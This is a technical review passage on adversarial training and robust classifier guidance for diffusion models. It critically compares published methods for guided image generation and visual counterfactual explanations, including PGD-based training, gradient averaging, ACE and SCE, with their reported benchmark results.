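Ordinary training lowers a classifier's loss on photographs as they are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each photograph that an attacker could make within a fixed limit. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, write this as

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

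where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights. The set $\Delta$, called the threat model, contains the changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make. A common choice is every change whose length $\|\delta\|_2$ is at most some radius.

Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical for a deep network, so the usual method approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Each PGD step changes the image in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the total change exceeds the radius, PGD scales it back to the limit. After a few steps, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to classify the perturbed image correctly.

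In the small smile classifier, the logit has a slope of 2 in the mouth and 0.06 in each of 10,000 pixels. The pixel slopes have a combined length of $0.06\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=6$. An attacker who can change the mouth and pixels by a total distance of 0.5 can lower the logit by $0.5\times\sqrt{2^2+6^2}\approx3.2$. For a smiling face with a logit of 2, this lowers the probability of "smiling" from 0.88 to 0.24. If training had reduced the pixel slopes to zero, the attacker could lower the logit by only 1, and the probability would still be 0.73.

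The pixels contain some real evidence, which adds 0.18 on average to the logit in favour of the right answer. But an attack on the pixels alone lowers that logit by 3, so the best weight for them under attack is zero.

Discarding this evidence makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary photographs. In Ganz and colleagues' experiments, an 18-layer network with ordinary training classified 93.61% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0.00% under an attack of radius 0.5. With adversarial training at that radius, it classified 86.79% correctly without an attack and 60.82% under attack.

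Adversarial training penalises slopes that continue across the whole radius. Kawar and colleagues go further and write that any change to the classifier's gradients would necessarily affect its training loss. This claim is too strong, because the ripple described earlier, with a height of 0.001, raises even the worst-case loss by at most 0.001. The ripple could also send PGD in the wrong direction, which would weaken the attack and lower the training loss. So although researchers observe smoother gradients in trained networks, the formula does not guarantee them.

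### Gradients that people can recognise

A classifier has perceptually aligned gradients if following its input gradients produces features that humans associate with the target class. Ganz and colleagues credit the discovery to Tsipras and colleagues (2019), who found such gradients in adversarially trained classifiers but not in ordinary ones.

Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used the effect to generate images from a single adversarially trained classifier. Their images resembled the target class without the extra objective terms that earlier methods added to keep pictures coherent. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) explain in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* that this was surprising because following an ordinary classifier's gradient usually just makes a picture grainy.

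Kaur and colleagues asked whether the effect depends on adversarial training. They tested randomized smoothing, another way to make a classifier robust, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

With this average, the predicted class is guaranteed to stay the same within a certain distance of $x$. Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with added noise ($\sigma=0.5$) and averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. They limited the total change to a length of 40, equivalent to changing each colour value in a 224 × 224 pixel photograph by about a tenth of the brightness range. The resulting images took on recognisable features of the target class.

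The noise level affected the kind of features that appeared. At $\sigma=1$, the procedure tended to draw one coherent object, while at $\sigma=0.25$ it scattered pieces of the object across the picture. Even at $\sigma=0.5$, some images lacked overall coherence, such as a solar dish made of several overlapping dishes. This evidence is all visual, and Ganz and colleagues note that the field has no numerical measure of perceptual alignment.

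Ganz and colleagues then asked whether, conversely, training for aligned gradients makes a classifier robust. They added a loss that encourages the classifier's gradient for each class to point in the same direction as a reference gradient, and trained only on unperturbed images. They computed their best reference gradients by subtracting a diffusion model's unconditional prediction from its conditional one, the same difference that classifier-free guidance uses.

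On CIFAR-10, this classifier reached 55.39% accuracy under the attack of radius 0.5, close to the 60.82% from adversarial training. At radius 1, which neither classifier was trained for, it reached 30.43%, compared with 18.81% from adversarial training. Increasing the weight of the alignment loss made the gradients look more like the target class and made the classifier more robust.

The answer to the converse question seems to be yes, but the experiment does not isolate human perception as the cause. In a cruder version, every gradient for a class pointed towards the same arbitrary photograph of that class. A single photograph is a poor summary of what people associate with a class, yet this version still raised accuracy under attack from 0.00% to 46.63%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having any consistent, image-like gradient. The better version has limited use for guidance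 because it requires a conditional diffusion model, and anyone who has one can use classifier-free guidance instead.

### A robust classifier for noisy images

Classifier guidance needs a classifier that works at every noise level, so an off-the-shelf robust classifier for clean photographs is unsuitable. Kawar and colleagues trained a new one for ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, with the same architecture as Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-trained classifier. Each training image goes through four steps:

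1. Pick a random noise level and add that much Gaussian noise to the photograph.
2. Attack the noisy image with up to seven PGD steps of size 0.083, keeping the total change within an $L_2$ radius of 0.5.
3. Stop the attack as soon as the classifier gives the wrong class.
4. Update the classifier's weights to give the correct class for the resulting image.

The radius is small. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the image's 49,152 colour values, alters each by about 0.002. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 moves the image more than four times as far, but in a random direction, whereas the attack moves it in the most damaging direction.

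Stopping the attack early matters because a full attack on an already noisy image could overwhelm the classifier. At the start of training, the classifier gets many noisy images wrong without an attack, so it trains on those unchanged. As it improves, the attacks have to go further to fool it. But the classifier still trains on images that only just fool it, which is easier than training on the worst case in the min-max formula.

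Kawar and colleagues compared the classifiers' gradients by using them to edit clean photographs towards a target class, within a much larger radius of 100. The robust classifier's images had less adversarial noise and clearer features of the target class than those from Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier.

### What improved on ImageNet

Kawar and colleagues then guided Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model with each classifier and generated 50,000 images, 50 for each class. "Standard" in the table means the noise-trained classifier without adversarial training.

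| | Unguided | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Most of the improvement in FID comes from guidance itself. The robust classifier accounts for only a further 0.12, and Kawar and colleagues give no margin of error. The difference was even smaller in their tests on CIFAR-10, where the best FID was 7.58 with the robust classifier, 7.62 with the standard one and 7.67 without guidance. For comparison, training the diffusion model for 300,000 steps instead of 200,000 changed its unguided FID by 0.24.

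The lower recall may suggest that robust guidance reduces variety. But the comparison used a guidance scale of 1 for the robust classifier and 0.5 for the standard one, because these gave the best FID for each. At equal scales, the robust classifier does at least as well on both measures:

| Guidance scale | Standard: precision | Standard: recall | Robust: precision | Robust: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
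| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

The higher guidance scale therefore causes the loss of variety. A developer who needs varied images can use the robust classifier at a lower scale.

Kawar and colleagues also see theoretical support in their finding that the robust classifier worked best at a scale of 1, the value that Bayes' rule gives. But that value applies to an unconditional diffusion model. Their model already receives the class label and so targets $p(x\mid y)$, which means that the correct scale is in theory 0. On CIFAR-10, the best scale for both classifiers was 0.125.

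### What people preferred

To test visual quality more directly, Kawar and colleagues generated 200 pairs of images, using the robust classifier for one image and the standard classifier for the other. Each pair had the same class and random seed. They showed people the pairs with the class name and asked, "Which image is more realistic, and more aligned to the description?" Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier's image, 32.4% favoured the standard classifier's, and the rest were "Same". Excluding "Same" answers, the majority preferred the robust classifier's image in 123 pairs and the standard classifier's in 63.

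This difference is too large to be chance, but the robust classifier again used twice the guidance scale, so part of the preference may be for stronger guidance. The question also combined realism with fit to the label, so we can't tell from the answers which of the two improved.

No separate evaluator checked the class of the finished images. Even that check would not have isolated the classifier's effect, because the diffusion model had also received the label and could have produced the right class without the classifier's help. A clearer experiment would use an unconditional diffusion model, in which the class can come only from guidance, and have separate evaluators and people judge the class.

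The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Väth and colleagues, which did use an unconditional diffusion model. Separate evaluators accepted far more of the images guided by a robust classifier than of those guided by ordinary ones. This supports robust guidance in general, but the experiment didn't test Kawar and colleagues' classifier.

### Correcting a flow model

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam et al., 2026) applies adversarial training to flow matching models. These models turn noise into an image by following a learned velocity field, the way a floating object follows a current. Errors in the learned field make some images look wrong.

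The method first runs the field backwards from real photographs. If the field is reversible, running the model forwards from any point on these backward paths leads back to a real photograph. The method therefore trains a classifier to tell backward-path samples from the model's own samples at each time. During generation, a step along this classifier's gradient moves the image towards the backward paths.

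On CIFAR-10, one correction step lowered a flow model's FID from 4.34 to 3.57 and raised the number of network evaluations from 40 to 42. Five steps lowered the FID to 3.47 with 50 evaluations. When Bojan and colleagues removed adversarial training, additional correction steps no longer improved the images consistently. This is evidence that adversarial training makes a classifier's gradient more useful, at least for this task.

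The classifier predicts whether a sample is on a good path, and FID measures overall resemblance to real images, so the results do not show whether a robust classifier can add a requested attribute. Bojan and colleagues describe how to extend the classifier to class labels but offer only an illustration. A second network, trained to estimate the gradient without a classifier, did slightly better, with an FID of 3.45 using one correction step and 3.37 using eleven. Bojan and colleagues used only this second network in their larger ImageNet experiment.

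### Explaining a standard classifier with help from a robust one

Sometimes the classifier can't be replaced because it is the one being studied. A hospital may want to know what makes its classifier predict pneumonia, and counterfactual images can help by showing what would have to change in a scan to change the prediction. Images guided by a robust classifier would explain that classifier instead of the hospital's, but following the gradient of the hospital's classifier may add only an invisible pattern to the scan.

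Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, combine the two gradients. Let $v$ be the gradient of the standard classifier's log-probability for the target class, and $w$ the robust classifier's. They draw a cone of directions within an angle $\alpha$ of $v$, and project $w$ onto it:

$$P(w)=\begin{cases}w & \text{if }\angle(w,v)\le\alpha\\[2pt] \langle u,w\rangle\,u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

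$$u=\cos\alpha\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}+\sin\alpha\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|}$$

Here $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$, and $u$ is the direction on the edge of the cone closest to $w$. If the robust gradient is inside the cone, the method uses it unchanged. Otherwise it uses $u$. It then scales the result to a fixed length and subtracts a term that keeps the image close to the original.

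Augustin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 30° and state that the projected direction always raises the standard classifier's score. A small step along the edge of the cone achieves $\cos 30°$, or 87%, of the largest possible gain. But the score falls if the two gradients are more than 120° apart, because $\langle u,w\rangle$ is then negative and the formula reverses the direction.

Suppose a robust smile classifier responds only to the mouth. Its gradient is 72° from the standard smile classifier's, so the method uses a direction on the edge of the cone. When the standard classifier's logit reaches 2, the mouth has completed 27% of a smile, compared with 10% under the standard gradient alone. Despite this improvement, the standard classifier still accepts the face long before the woman is properly smiling.

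### How well the cone works

Augustin and colleagues support the cone mainly with example images. They made their main measurements with a robust classifier as the guide, which needs no cone. In that setting, their method had an FID of 17.6, compared with 27.9 for Blended Diffusion, an earlier diffusion editor, and 25.6 for a method that optimises pixels directly against the robust classifier.

They also asked 20 people, in separate questions, whether the images were realistic and whether the changes were meaningful. People judged 62.0% of their method's images to have meaningful changes and 34.7% to be realistic, compared with 38.7% and 52.2% for Blended Diffusion. Blended Diffusion's edits were thus less often meaningful but more often realistic, a difference that a single question about both, like Kawar and colleagues', would have hidden.

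Väth and colleagues used this cone projection to blend the gradients in their experiment, and the table shows its effect for each guiding predictor. The evaluator columns give the lowest and highest shares of images accepted as the target class by separate evaluators. These columns exclude the robust classifier because the cone projection uses its gradient. The guiding predictor's own acceptance rate is for images made with the cone projection.

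| Guiding predictor | Its own acceptance rate | Evaluators, without cone | Evaluators, with cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99% | 6–10% | 38–43% |
| Noise-trained classifier | 99% | 21–30% | 48–57% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 5–20% | 36–54% |
| Swin | 90% | 6–28% | 41–64% |
| SimCLR | 45% | 1–3% | 7–17% |
| Untrained network | 0% | 0–4% | 14–23% |

The cone increases the evaluators' acceptance rates for every guiding predictor, but they remain far below the guiding predictor's own. With SimCLR, the results are worse than with an untrained network. SimCLR's gradient apparently hinders the robust classifier more than a meaningless gradient does.

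The untrained network's results also show why the cone can give misleading explanations, because recognisable features can come entirely from the robust classifier. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that, over 100 images and 100 denoising steps, the two classifiers' gradients were more than 60° apart in 97.73% of cases. The method therefore almost always used the edge of the cone, where the robust classifier contributes to the direction.

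Two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space, like the space of images, are nearly always close to 90° apart, so such large angles suggest that the two classifiers' gradients have little in common. The direction on the edge of the cone still comes mostly from the standard classifier, whose part has a weight of 0.87, compared with 0.5 for the robust part. But if the standard part is a faint pattern and the robust part is a coherent shape, people will mainly see the shape.

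Suppose the hospital's classifier detects heart disease from pacemakers, while the robust classifier relies on heart size. A counterfactual image made with the cone might show an enlarged heart, and a doctor looking for faults would conclude that the hospital's classifier relies on heart size and miss its reliance on pacemakers. It is safer to treat each visible change as a hypothesis and test it by changing only that cue in ordinary scans.

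If the user only wants a good edited image, the robust classifier's influence does no harm, but in Väth and colleagues' tests the robust classifier alone did better than any of the combinations. The cone is therefore most useful when the user wants the edit to satisfy a particular standard classifier.

### Training cost and accuracy

Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. With seven steps before each weight update, adversarial training can require about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, although early stopping may reduce this. Kawar and colleagues trained their classifier for 240,000 iterations with batches of 128 images on two Nvidia A40 GPUs. A developer who wants to guide towards an attribute that ImageNet doesn't label, such as a smile or an effusion, would have to train a new robust classifier.

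Limited data can be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Ganz and colleagues trained the same network on STL, which has only 5,000 training photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on unperturbed images was 82.60% after ordinary training but 54.99% after adversarial training with an $L_2$ limit. Medical datasets often contain few examples of a disease. A guiding classifier that misclassifies nearly half of unperturbed images could steer generation towards the wrong features, even if its gradients look clear.

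Robust classifiers also tend to rely on shape and neglect texture. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) generated images to raise one classifier's confidence while lowering another's. When they favoured a robust classifier over a standard one of the same architecture, the objects kept their shapes but acquired smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. For one cabbage image, the robust classifier's confidence rose from 0.57 to 0.82, while the standard classifier's fell from 0.95 to 0.00. A robust classifier may therefore be a poor guide for attributes that appear mainly in fine texture, such as early skin disease.

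### Choosing the attack radius

With a small attack radius, the classifier can still rely on patterns slightly larger than the attack, but a large radius can remove the attribute itself. In the smile example, the mouths in smiling and unsmiling photographs differ by 2. If an attacker can move the mouth by 1, both can be made to look the same, and no classifier can distinguish them. The largest usable radius depends on the attribute, since a mild effusion may change an X-ray much less than a broad smile changes a face.

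Published image scores help little with the choice. On CIFAR-10, Kawar and colleagues tried three $L_2$ radii and two limits on the change per pixel, with five, seven or nine attack steps. All fifteen combinations had an FID between 7.60 and 7.67, compared with 7.67 for the unguided model. Ganz and colleagues cite Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) as finding perceptually aligned gradients in classifiers trained with a small radius. A developer could therefore start with a small radius and increase it only if separate evaluators still find invisible changes.

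The type of limit also matters, because a classifier trained against one kind of attack may be weak against another. In Ganz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the classifier trained with an $L_2$ limit had only 19.63% accuracy when an attacker could change every value by up to 8/255. For their cone, Augustin and colleagues chose a classifier trained against several types of attack, because earlier work had found that such a classifier produced better counterfactual images.

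Guidance normally goes far beyond any training radius. Kawar and colleagues trained within a radius of 0.5 but used a radius of 100 for their demonstration edits. Robustness also declines quickly outside the training radius. In Ganz and colleagues' experiment, accuracy under attack fell from 60.82% at 0.5 to 18.81% at 1. Adversarial training therefore doesn't guarantee that a heavily edited image is free of shortcuts. It is encouraging that recognisable features appear at such distances, but each new system needs its own test.

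### Visible cues that no small attack can remove

Ideally, the threat model would include every change that leaves the correct label the same. Ganz and colleagues point out that nobody can define that set rigorously, so researchers use small changes instead. Adding a pacemaker to a scan is a larger change than any such limit allows. If the pacemaker covers 20 × 20 pixels and changes each by 0.5, it moves the image a distance of 10, which is 20 times Kawar and colleagues' radius. The attack can't add or remove it during training, so a classifier can rely on it without penalty.

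Adversarial training may even increase this reliance, because it prevents the classifier from using faint evidence and so forces it to use larger features. In the photograph collection where most smiling people are young, apparent age is a large, stable feature that predicts smiling correctly 80% of the time. A robust classifier could learn to use age and then guide the generator to make the sixty-year-old woman look convincingly thirty, without adding an invisible pattern or a smile. A robust evaluator trained on the same photographs could accept the result.

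This argument follows from the definition of the attack, and how much it matters will vary between datasets. A developer can measure this by running the same cue-flipping test on a robust and a standard classifier trained on the same data. If both respond to the cue, the training data needs balancing first.

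## Remedies that leave the classifier's training alone or change it little

Making a classifier adversarially robust requires a new training run, up to eight times the usual computation, and enough labelled images to offset a loss of accuracy. A developer without those resources who can still retrain the classifier can simply add noise to its training images. If the classifier is already trained and must stay as it is, the developer can change how the sampler uses its gradient, pass the edit through the diffusion model, or guide the sampler with a smoother copy of the classifier. The most drastic option is to replace the classifier with another kind of model.

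### Training the guide on noisy images

Classifier guidance normally uses a classifier trained on noisy images, because ordinary classifiers soon fail as noise is added. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, a classifier trained on clean portraits to recognise women fell to chance accuracy on images noised for less than a quarter of the diffusion steps.

Noise training also shrinks the pixel weights in the small smile classifier. If a quantity has variance $v$ among photographs of the same class, training with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$ multiplies its best slope by $v/(v+\sigma^2)$. The mouth has a variance of 1 and each pixel has a variance of 0.01, so the pixels lose a much larger share of their weight than the mouth does.

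| Noise in training (standard deviation) | Slope in the mouth | Slope in each pixel | Pixels' share of the gain from a gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.06 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.059 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.03 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.0023 | 2% |

A noise-trained classifier therefore loses its advantage as the image becomes clean. In Väth and colleagues' experiment, separate evaluators accepted only slightly more of the images it guided than of the images guided by the best ordinary classifiers.

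The cost is a new classifier for every attribute and every noise schedule. Shen and colleagues describe a cheaper route that needs no labels. A new network $f_\psi$ receives the noisy image and learns to reproduce the features that an existing classifier $f_\phi$ computes from the clean one:

$$\min_\psi\ \mathbb E\big[d\big(f_\psi(x_t,t),\,f_\phi(x_0)\big)\big]$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between the two outputs. The new noise-trained network will also reproduce the old classifier's visible shortcuts, such as detecting heart disease from pacemakers.

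### Averaging the gradient over altered copies

Training-free guidance uses the classifier as it is. Shen and colleagues propose random augmentation to make its gradient less adversarial. At each denoising step, their algorithm does the following:

1. Take the ordinary denoising step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$, and compute the estimate of the finished image, $\hat x_0$.
2. Make about ten altered copies of $\hat x_0$ by shifting it, resizing it, adjusting its colours or blanking out a patch.
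3. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss for each copy, and average the gradients.
4. Move $x_{t-1}$ against the average gradient.

With $\mathcal T$ for the set of alterations, the averaged gradient is

$$g_t=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{T\in\mathcal T}\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell\big(f_\phi(T(\hat x_0)),y\big)$$

Shifting helps because moving an image three pixels to the left leaves a smile intact but stops a pixel pattern from matching the classifier's weights. In the small smile classifier, ten different shifts give each pixel ten unrelated slopes of $+0.06$ or $-0.06$, whose average is typically about 0.019 in size. The pixels' contribution to the gain falls from 36 to 3.6, while the mouth still contributes 4 if the classifier recognises the shifted mouths. The smile's share of the gain then rises from 10% to 53%, and thirty shifts would raise it to 77%.

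This protection fails for patterns that look the same after a shift, such as a slight roughness over the whole face. If the classifier associates that texture with smiling, all ten gradients will point toward adding it.

Shen and colleagues reject adding Gaussian noise to the copies because an image has so many dimensions that a good average would take an impractical number of them. For the small smile classifier, no number of copies would help. Averaging over noisy copies during guidance only smooths out local variation in the gradient, and this classifier's gradient is the same for every image. Adding noise during training, by contrast, reduces the pixel weights themselves.

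Shen and colleagues give a bound on how smooth the loss becomes after averaging over perturbations. The bound assumes that the perturbation is random, independent of the image and spread over every direction in pixel space. A shift or a blanked-out patch does not exactly meet any of these conditions, so the bound is a reason to try the method but does not guarantee that it will work.

The method adds little computing time, because the classifier is much smaller than the diffusion model. On one Nvidia A100 GPU, a denoising step took 0.541 seconds without augmentation, 0.571 with ten copies and 0.625 with thirty.

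When Shen and colleagues repeated their test without a diffusion model, the accumulated gradient of an ordinary ResNet-50 with augmentation showed the colour and shape of the target bird. Their numerical results combine augmentation with a second change, a step size that adapts to the gradient:

$$x_{t-1}\leftarrow x_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|}{\|g_t\|^2}\,g_t$$

They added both to FreeDoM, an existing training-free method, and used CLIP to steer an ImageNet diffusion model towards text prompts. A larger CLIP model scored the results. The score rose from 25.9 for FreeDoM alone to 27.7. The three other methods scored 24.3 to 25.7, and the lowest score came from one that averages over ten noisy copies. The scoring model is a different network from the guiding model, but both are CLIP models trained on the same kind of captioned images, so some patterns could transfer between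 them.

On portraits, the combined method also matched the requested face layouts, sketches and descriptions more closely than FreeDoM did, and it lowered FID by 5 to 11 points. Shen and colleagues do not mention a separate evaluator for how well the portraits match the requests.

None of these results shows how much augmentation contributes on its own. The adaptive step may even counteract augmentation when the guide is a classifier. The step's length is proportional to $1/\|g_t\|$, so it grows as the gradient shrinks. A confident classifier has a tiny gradient that consists largely of irregularities, and the formula would amplify them. A developer should test the two changes separately. Shen and colleagues say that adversarial gradients cannot be fully eliminated without training.

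### Averaging the gradient over time

The method in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* also works with a classifier trained only on clean images. It starts from the observation that classifying the estimate $\hat x_0$ restores most of the accuracy lost to noise, while the gradient still changes direction sharply from one denoising step to the next. The paper measures this as the change in the gradient divided by the change in the image:

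$$S_g=\frac{\big\|\nabla_{x_t}f(\hat x_0^{(x_t)})-\nabla_{x_{t-1}}f(\hat x_0^{(x_{t-1})})\big\|}{\|x_t-x_{t-1}\|}$$

Here $\hat x_0^{(x_t)}$ is the estimate of the finished image computed from $x_t$. To steady the gradient, the sampler keeps a moving average $\nu$ and uses it in place of the latest gradient $g$:

$$\nu\leftarrow0.99\,\nu+0.01\,g$$

The average starts at zero, and the method omits the usual correction for this by design. If the gradient were constant, the average would reach 33% of it after 40 steps, 63% after 100 and 98% after 400. Guidance is therefore weak at the beginning, when the estimate of the finished image is poor.

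With a weight of 0.99, the gradients became about as stable as those of a noise-trained classifier, especially in the less noisy half of the process. A variant based on Adam, a training algorithm that rescales each gradient by its recent size, made them less stable. The sampler has to backpropagate through the diffusion model as well as the classifier, which takes far more memory than guidance with a noise-trained classifier.

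The clearest results come from SportBalls, a synthetic dataset in which each image shows one of three kinds of ball on a white background. Class FID compares the generated images only with real images of the requested class, in this case baseballs.

| | Unguided | Guided with the moving average |
|---|---|---|
| Images classified as baseballs | 29.63% | 91.05% |
| FID | 54.37 | 69.64 |
| Class FID | 155.19 | 18.52 |

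FID gets worse because the full collection contains all three kinds of ball. On 1,024 CelebA-HQ portraits with the request "female", accuracy exceeded 99% and class FID fell by 7.52 points.

The guiding classifier itself measured the accuracy in both cases, so an invisible pattern could have produced the same figures.

Class FID provides better evidence because it uses the features of a separate Inception network. A fall from 155 to 19 would be hard to achieve without generating images of baseballs. The evidence for the portraits is less clear. About 64% of the faces in the collection already carry the label "female", so class FID had less room to fall, and the paper describes the changes to male faces as slight. Some of those faces may have changed just enough for the guiding classifier to relabel them.

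Averaging over time shrinks the part of the gradient that changes at random from step to step to about 7% of its size, but once the average has built up, it doesn't weaken a part that always points the same way. The pattern in the small smile classifier is constant in this way because the classifier's pixel weights never change. A moving average should therefore help against ripples, which send guidance in the wrong direction, but do little against the long slopes that let an unsmiling face get a high score.

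### Passing the edit through the diffusion model

*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, by Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, uses a diffusion model to filter an adversarial attack. Its method, Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations (ACE), edits a photograph $x$ in two stages.

In the first stage, an optimiser looks for a changed image $x'$ that the classifier assigns to the target class after filtering:

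$$\min_{x'}\ \mathcal L\big(F_\tau(x'),\,y'\big)+\lambda\,d(x',x)$$

The filter $F_\tau$ adds noise up to step $\tau$ and then denoises the result. The second term keeps the edit close to the original. Each of the 50 attack steps backpropagates through the whole filter, so a change lowers the loss only if it survives denoising. To save time and memory, ACE shortens the diffusion process. On CelebA it uses 50 diffusion steps, and the filter runs five of them.

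The second stage restores the parts of the photograph that did not need to change. ACE marks the regions where $x'$ differs most from $x$ and enlarges them slightly. It then noises and denoises the image again, at every step replacing everything outside the marked regions with an equally noisy version of the original. ACE needs about 500 passes through the diffusion model per edit, but it is still 3.6 times faster than DiME.

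The denoising does the filtering, and the added noise contributes little by itself. In the small smile classifier, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically shifts the logit by 0.6, but the invisible pattern raises it by 3.6 and would still be effective in the noisy image. An ideal denoiser shrinks each deviation by about the same factor as in the table for noise training. At a noise level of 0.1, it halves the pixel slopes, which raises the smile's share of the gain to only about 30%. At 0.5, the share would be 98%, but the denoiser would also redraw nearly all the fine detail in the photograph. ACE keeps the noise low to preserve the original, which limits how much it can filter out.

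For smile edits on CelebA, 99.86% of ACE's images changed the classifier's prediction. ACE had an FID of 1.27, compared with 3.17 for DiME, and changed an average of 2.94 attributes, compared with 3.72. An editor that added only an invisible pattern would also score well on all three measures.

Jeanneret and colleagues recognise part of the problem. FID scores small edits too favourably, because the comparison set contains the originals and most of their pixels are unchanged. They therefore split the photographs in two, edit one half and compare it with the other. By this measure, ACE's lead over DiME shrinks, with FIDs of 3.97 and 4.89 respectively.

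One of Jeanneret and colleagues' control experiments suggests that some edits exploit the filter. When they passed the first-stage images through the shortened diffusion process again, 99.97% changed the prediction. When they used all of the same model's denoising steps, 93.37% did. They expected this drop because the attack had optimised the images for the shortened process. About one edit in fifteen therefore depended on details of that process.

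ACE is meant to reveal what a classifier uses, so it rightly does not filter out visible shortcuts. Its edits suggested that a smile classifier responded to high cheekbones and red cheeks. Jeanneret and colleagues then photographed an unsmiling person with high cheekbones. The classifier labelled the photograph "smiling", and red make-up increased its confidence. Someone using the same classifier to add smiles would get raised cheekbones that are plausible under the diffusion model.

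A related trick in training-free guidance, called time travel, adds noise back after a guided step and repeats the step, which gives the diffusion model another chance to correct the image. Shen and colleagues prove that each repetition brings the images closer to the right distribution, but their bound depends on the length of the whole image vector. For a picture with 10,000 pixels and a typical amount of added noise, the guaranteed improvement is practically zero, so the proof doesn't explain why the trick may work well in practice.

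### Steering with a smoother copy of the classifier

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that a diffusion filter is not enough because a classifier can also behave erratically on realistic images. Their Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) leaves the original classifier unchanged and trains a copy to use for guidance. The copy learns to match the original's outputs on adversarially perturbed images and on blends of two images, with softened targets and smoother activation functions.

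SCE follows the copy's gradient back through a diffusion model. It restores the unchanged regions after every step, whereas ACE restores them only at the end. SCE stops as soon as the original classifier's prediction changes. If the user wants a second edit of the same photograph, SCE blocks the changes it made in the first.

To detect adversarial changes, Bender and colleagues trained another copy of the original classifier from different starting weights. Their non-adversarial rate is the share of successful edits that this second classifier also assigns to the target class. The rate excludes edits that failed to change the original classifier's prediction, so the table also gives, in brackets, the share of all attempted edits that both classifiers assigned to the target class. The bracketed values are calculated from the published figures.

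| Collection and classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, ResNet-18 | 98% (97%) | 91% (91%) | 78% (78%) | 93% (75%) |
| Blond hair, ResNet-18 | 80% (41%) | 64% (59%) | 52% (39%) | 98% (89%) |
| Smiling, with a copyright tag, ResNet-18 | 56% (19%) | 12% (11%) | 15% (9%) | 100% (94%) |
| Smiling, with a copyright tag, transformer | 55% (32%) | 16% (14%) | 11% (8%) | 64% (42%) |
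| Synthetic squares, ResNet-18 | 100% (3%) | 28% (9%) | 37% (9%) | 96% (96%) |
| Tumour slides (Camelyon17), ResNet-18 | 29% (16%) | 45% (41%) | 60% (47%) | 100% (53%) |

ACE's diffusion filter works very well for smiles, but on tumour slides the judge rejected seven in ten of the edits that had changed the original classifier's prediction. A filter tested on faces may therefore not work on medical images. SCE has the highest share of all attempts on five of the six tasks and the lowest on the sixth, ordinary smile edits. Its lead on the tumour slides shrinks from 40 points to 6 once failed edits are counted.

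The comparison favours SCE somewhat, because its guide and the judge are both copies of the same classifier. The judge also has that classifier's visible shortcuts. In the synthetic collection, the label depends on the brightness of a small square, but the classifier learned to use the background, which usually matched the label. SCE changed the background, and the judge accepted 96% of the results. These edits correctly explain the classifier's behaviour, but they would be wrong for a user who asked for a brighter square.

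Bender and colleagues also removed SCE's components one at a time on this collection. Without the diffusion model, the judge accepted only 41% of the successful edits. Without the smooth copy, the search changed the classifier's prediction in only 2% of attempts.

Bender and colleagues also run a test that does not depend on the judge. A simulated user who knows the true labels corrects the edited images, the classifier trains on them, and its accuracy is measured on images without the spurious correlation. For a ResNet-18 on the smile task with a copyright tag, SCE's images removed 69.6% of the classifier's errors, ACE's 37.8% and DiME's 3.0%. On the tumour slides, SCE's removed 22.0%, FastDiME's 16.3% and ACE's 7.0%. SCE's edits therefore carry more usable information about the classifier's mistakes, even if the judge counts too many of them as sound.

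### Editing without a pixel gradient

In Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, the editor never follows a classifier's gradient to the pixels. A pretrained image encoder, such as CLIP's, turns the photograph into a vector $z$. The method divides the space of such vectors into directions $v_k$, using attribute labels if they exist and otherwise the directions in which the vectors vary most. It then approximates the classifier by a linear score $w^\top z$ and moves along one direction until the score has the opposite sign:

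$$z'=z-\frac{2\,w^\top z}{w^\top v_k}\,v_k$$

A diffusion model decodes $z'$ into an image. If the score is −2 and moving one unit along "smile" raises it by 2, the edit moves two units and the score becomes +2. If moving one unit along "background" raises it by only 0.1, the formula gives an edit of 40 units, which may put $z'$ far outside what the decoder has learned.

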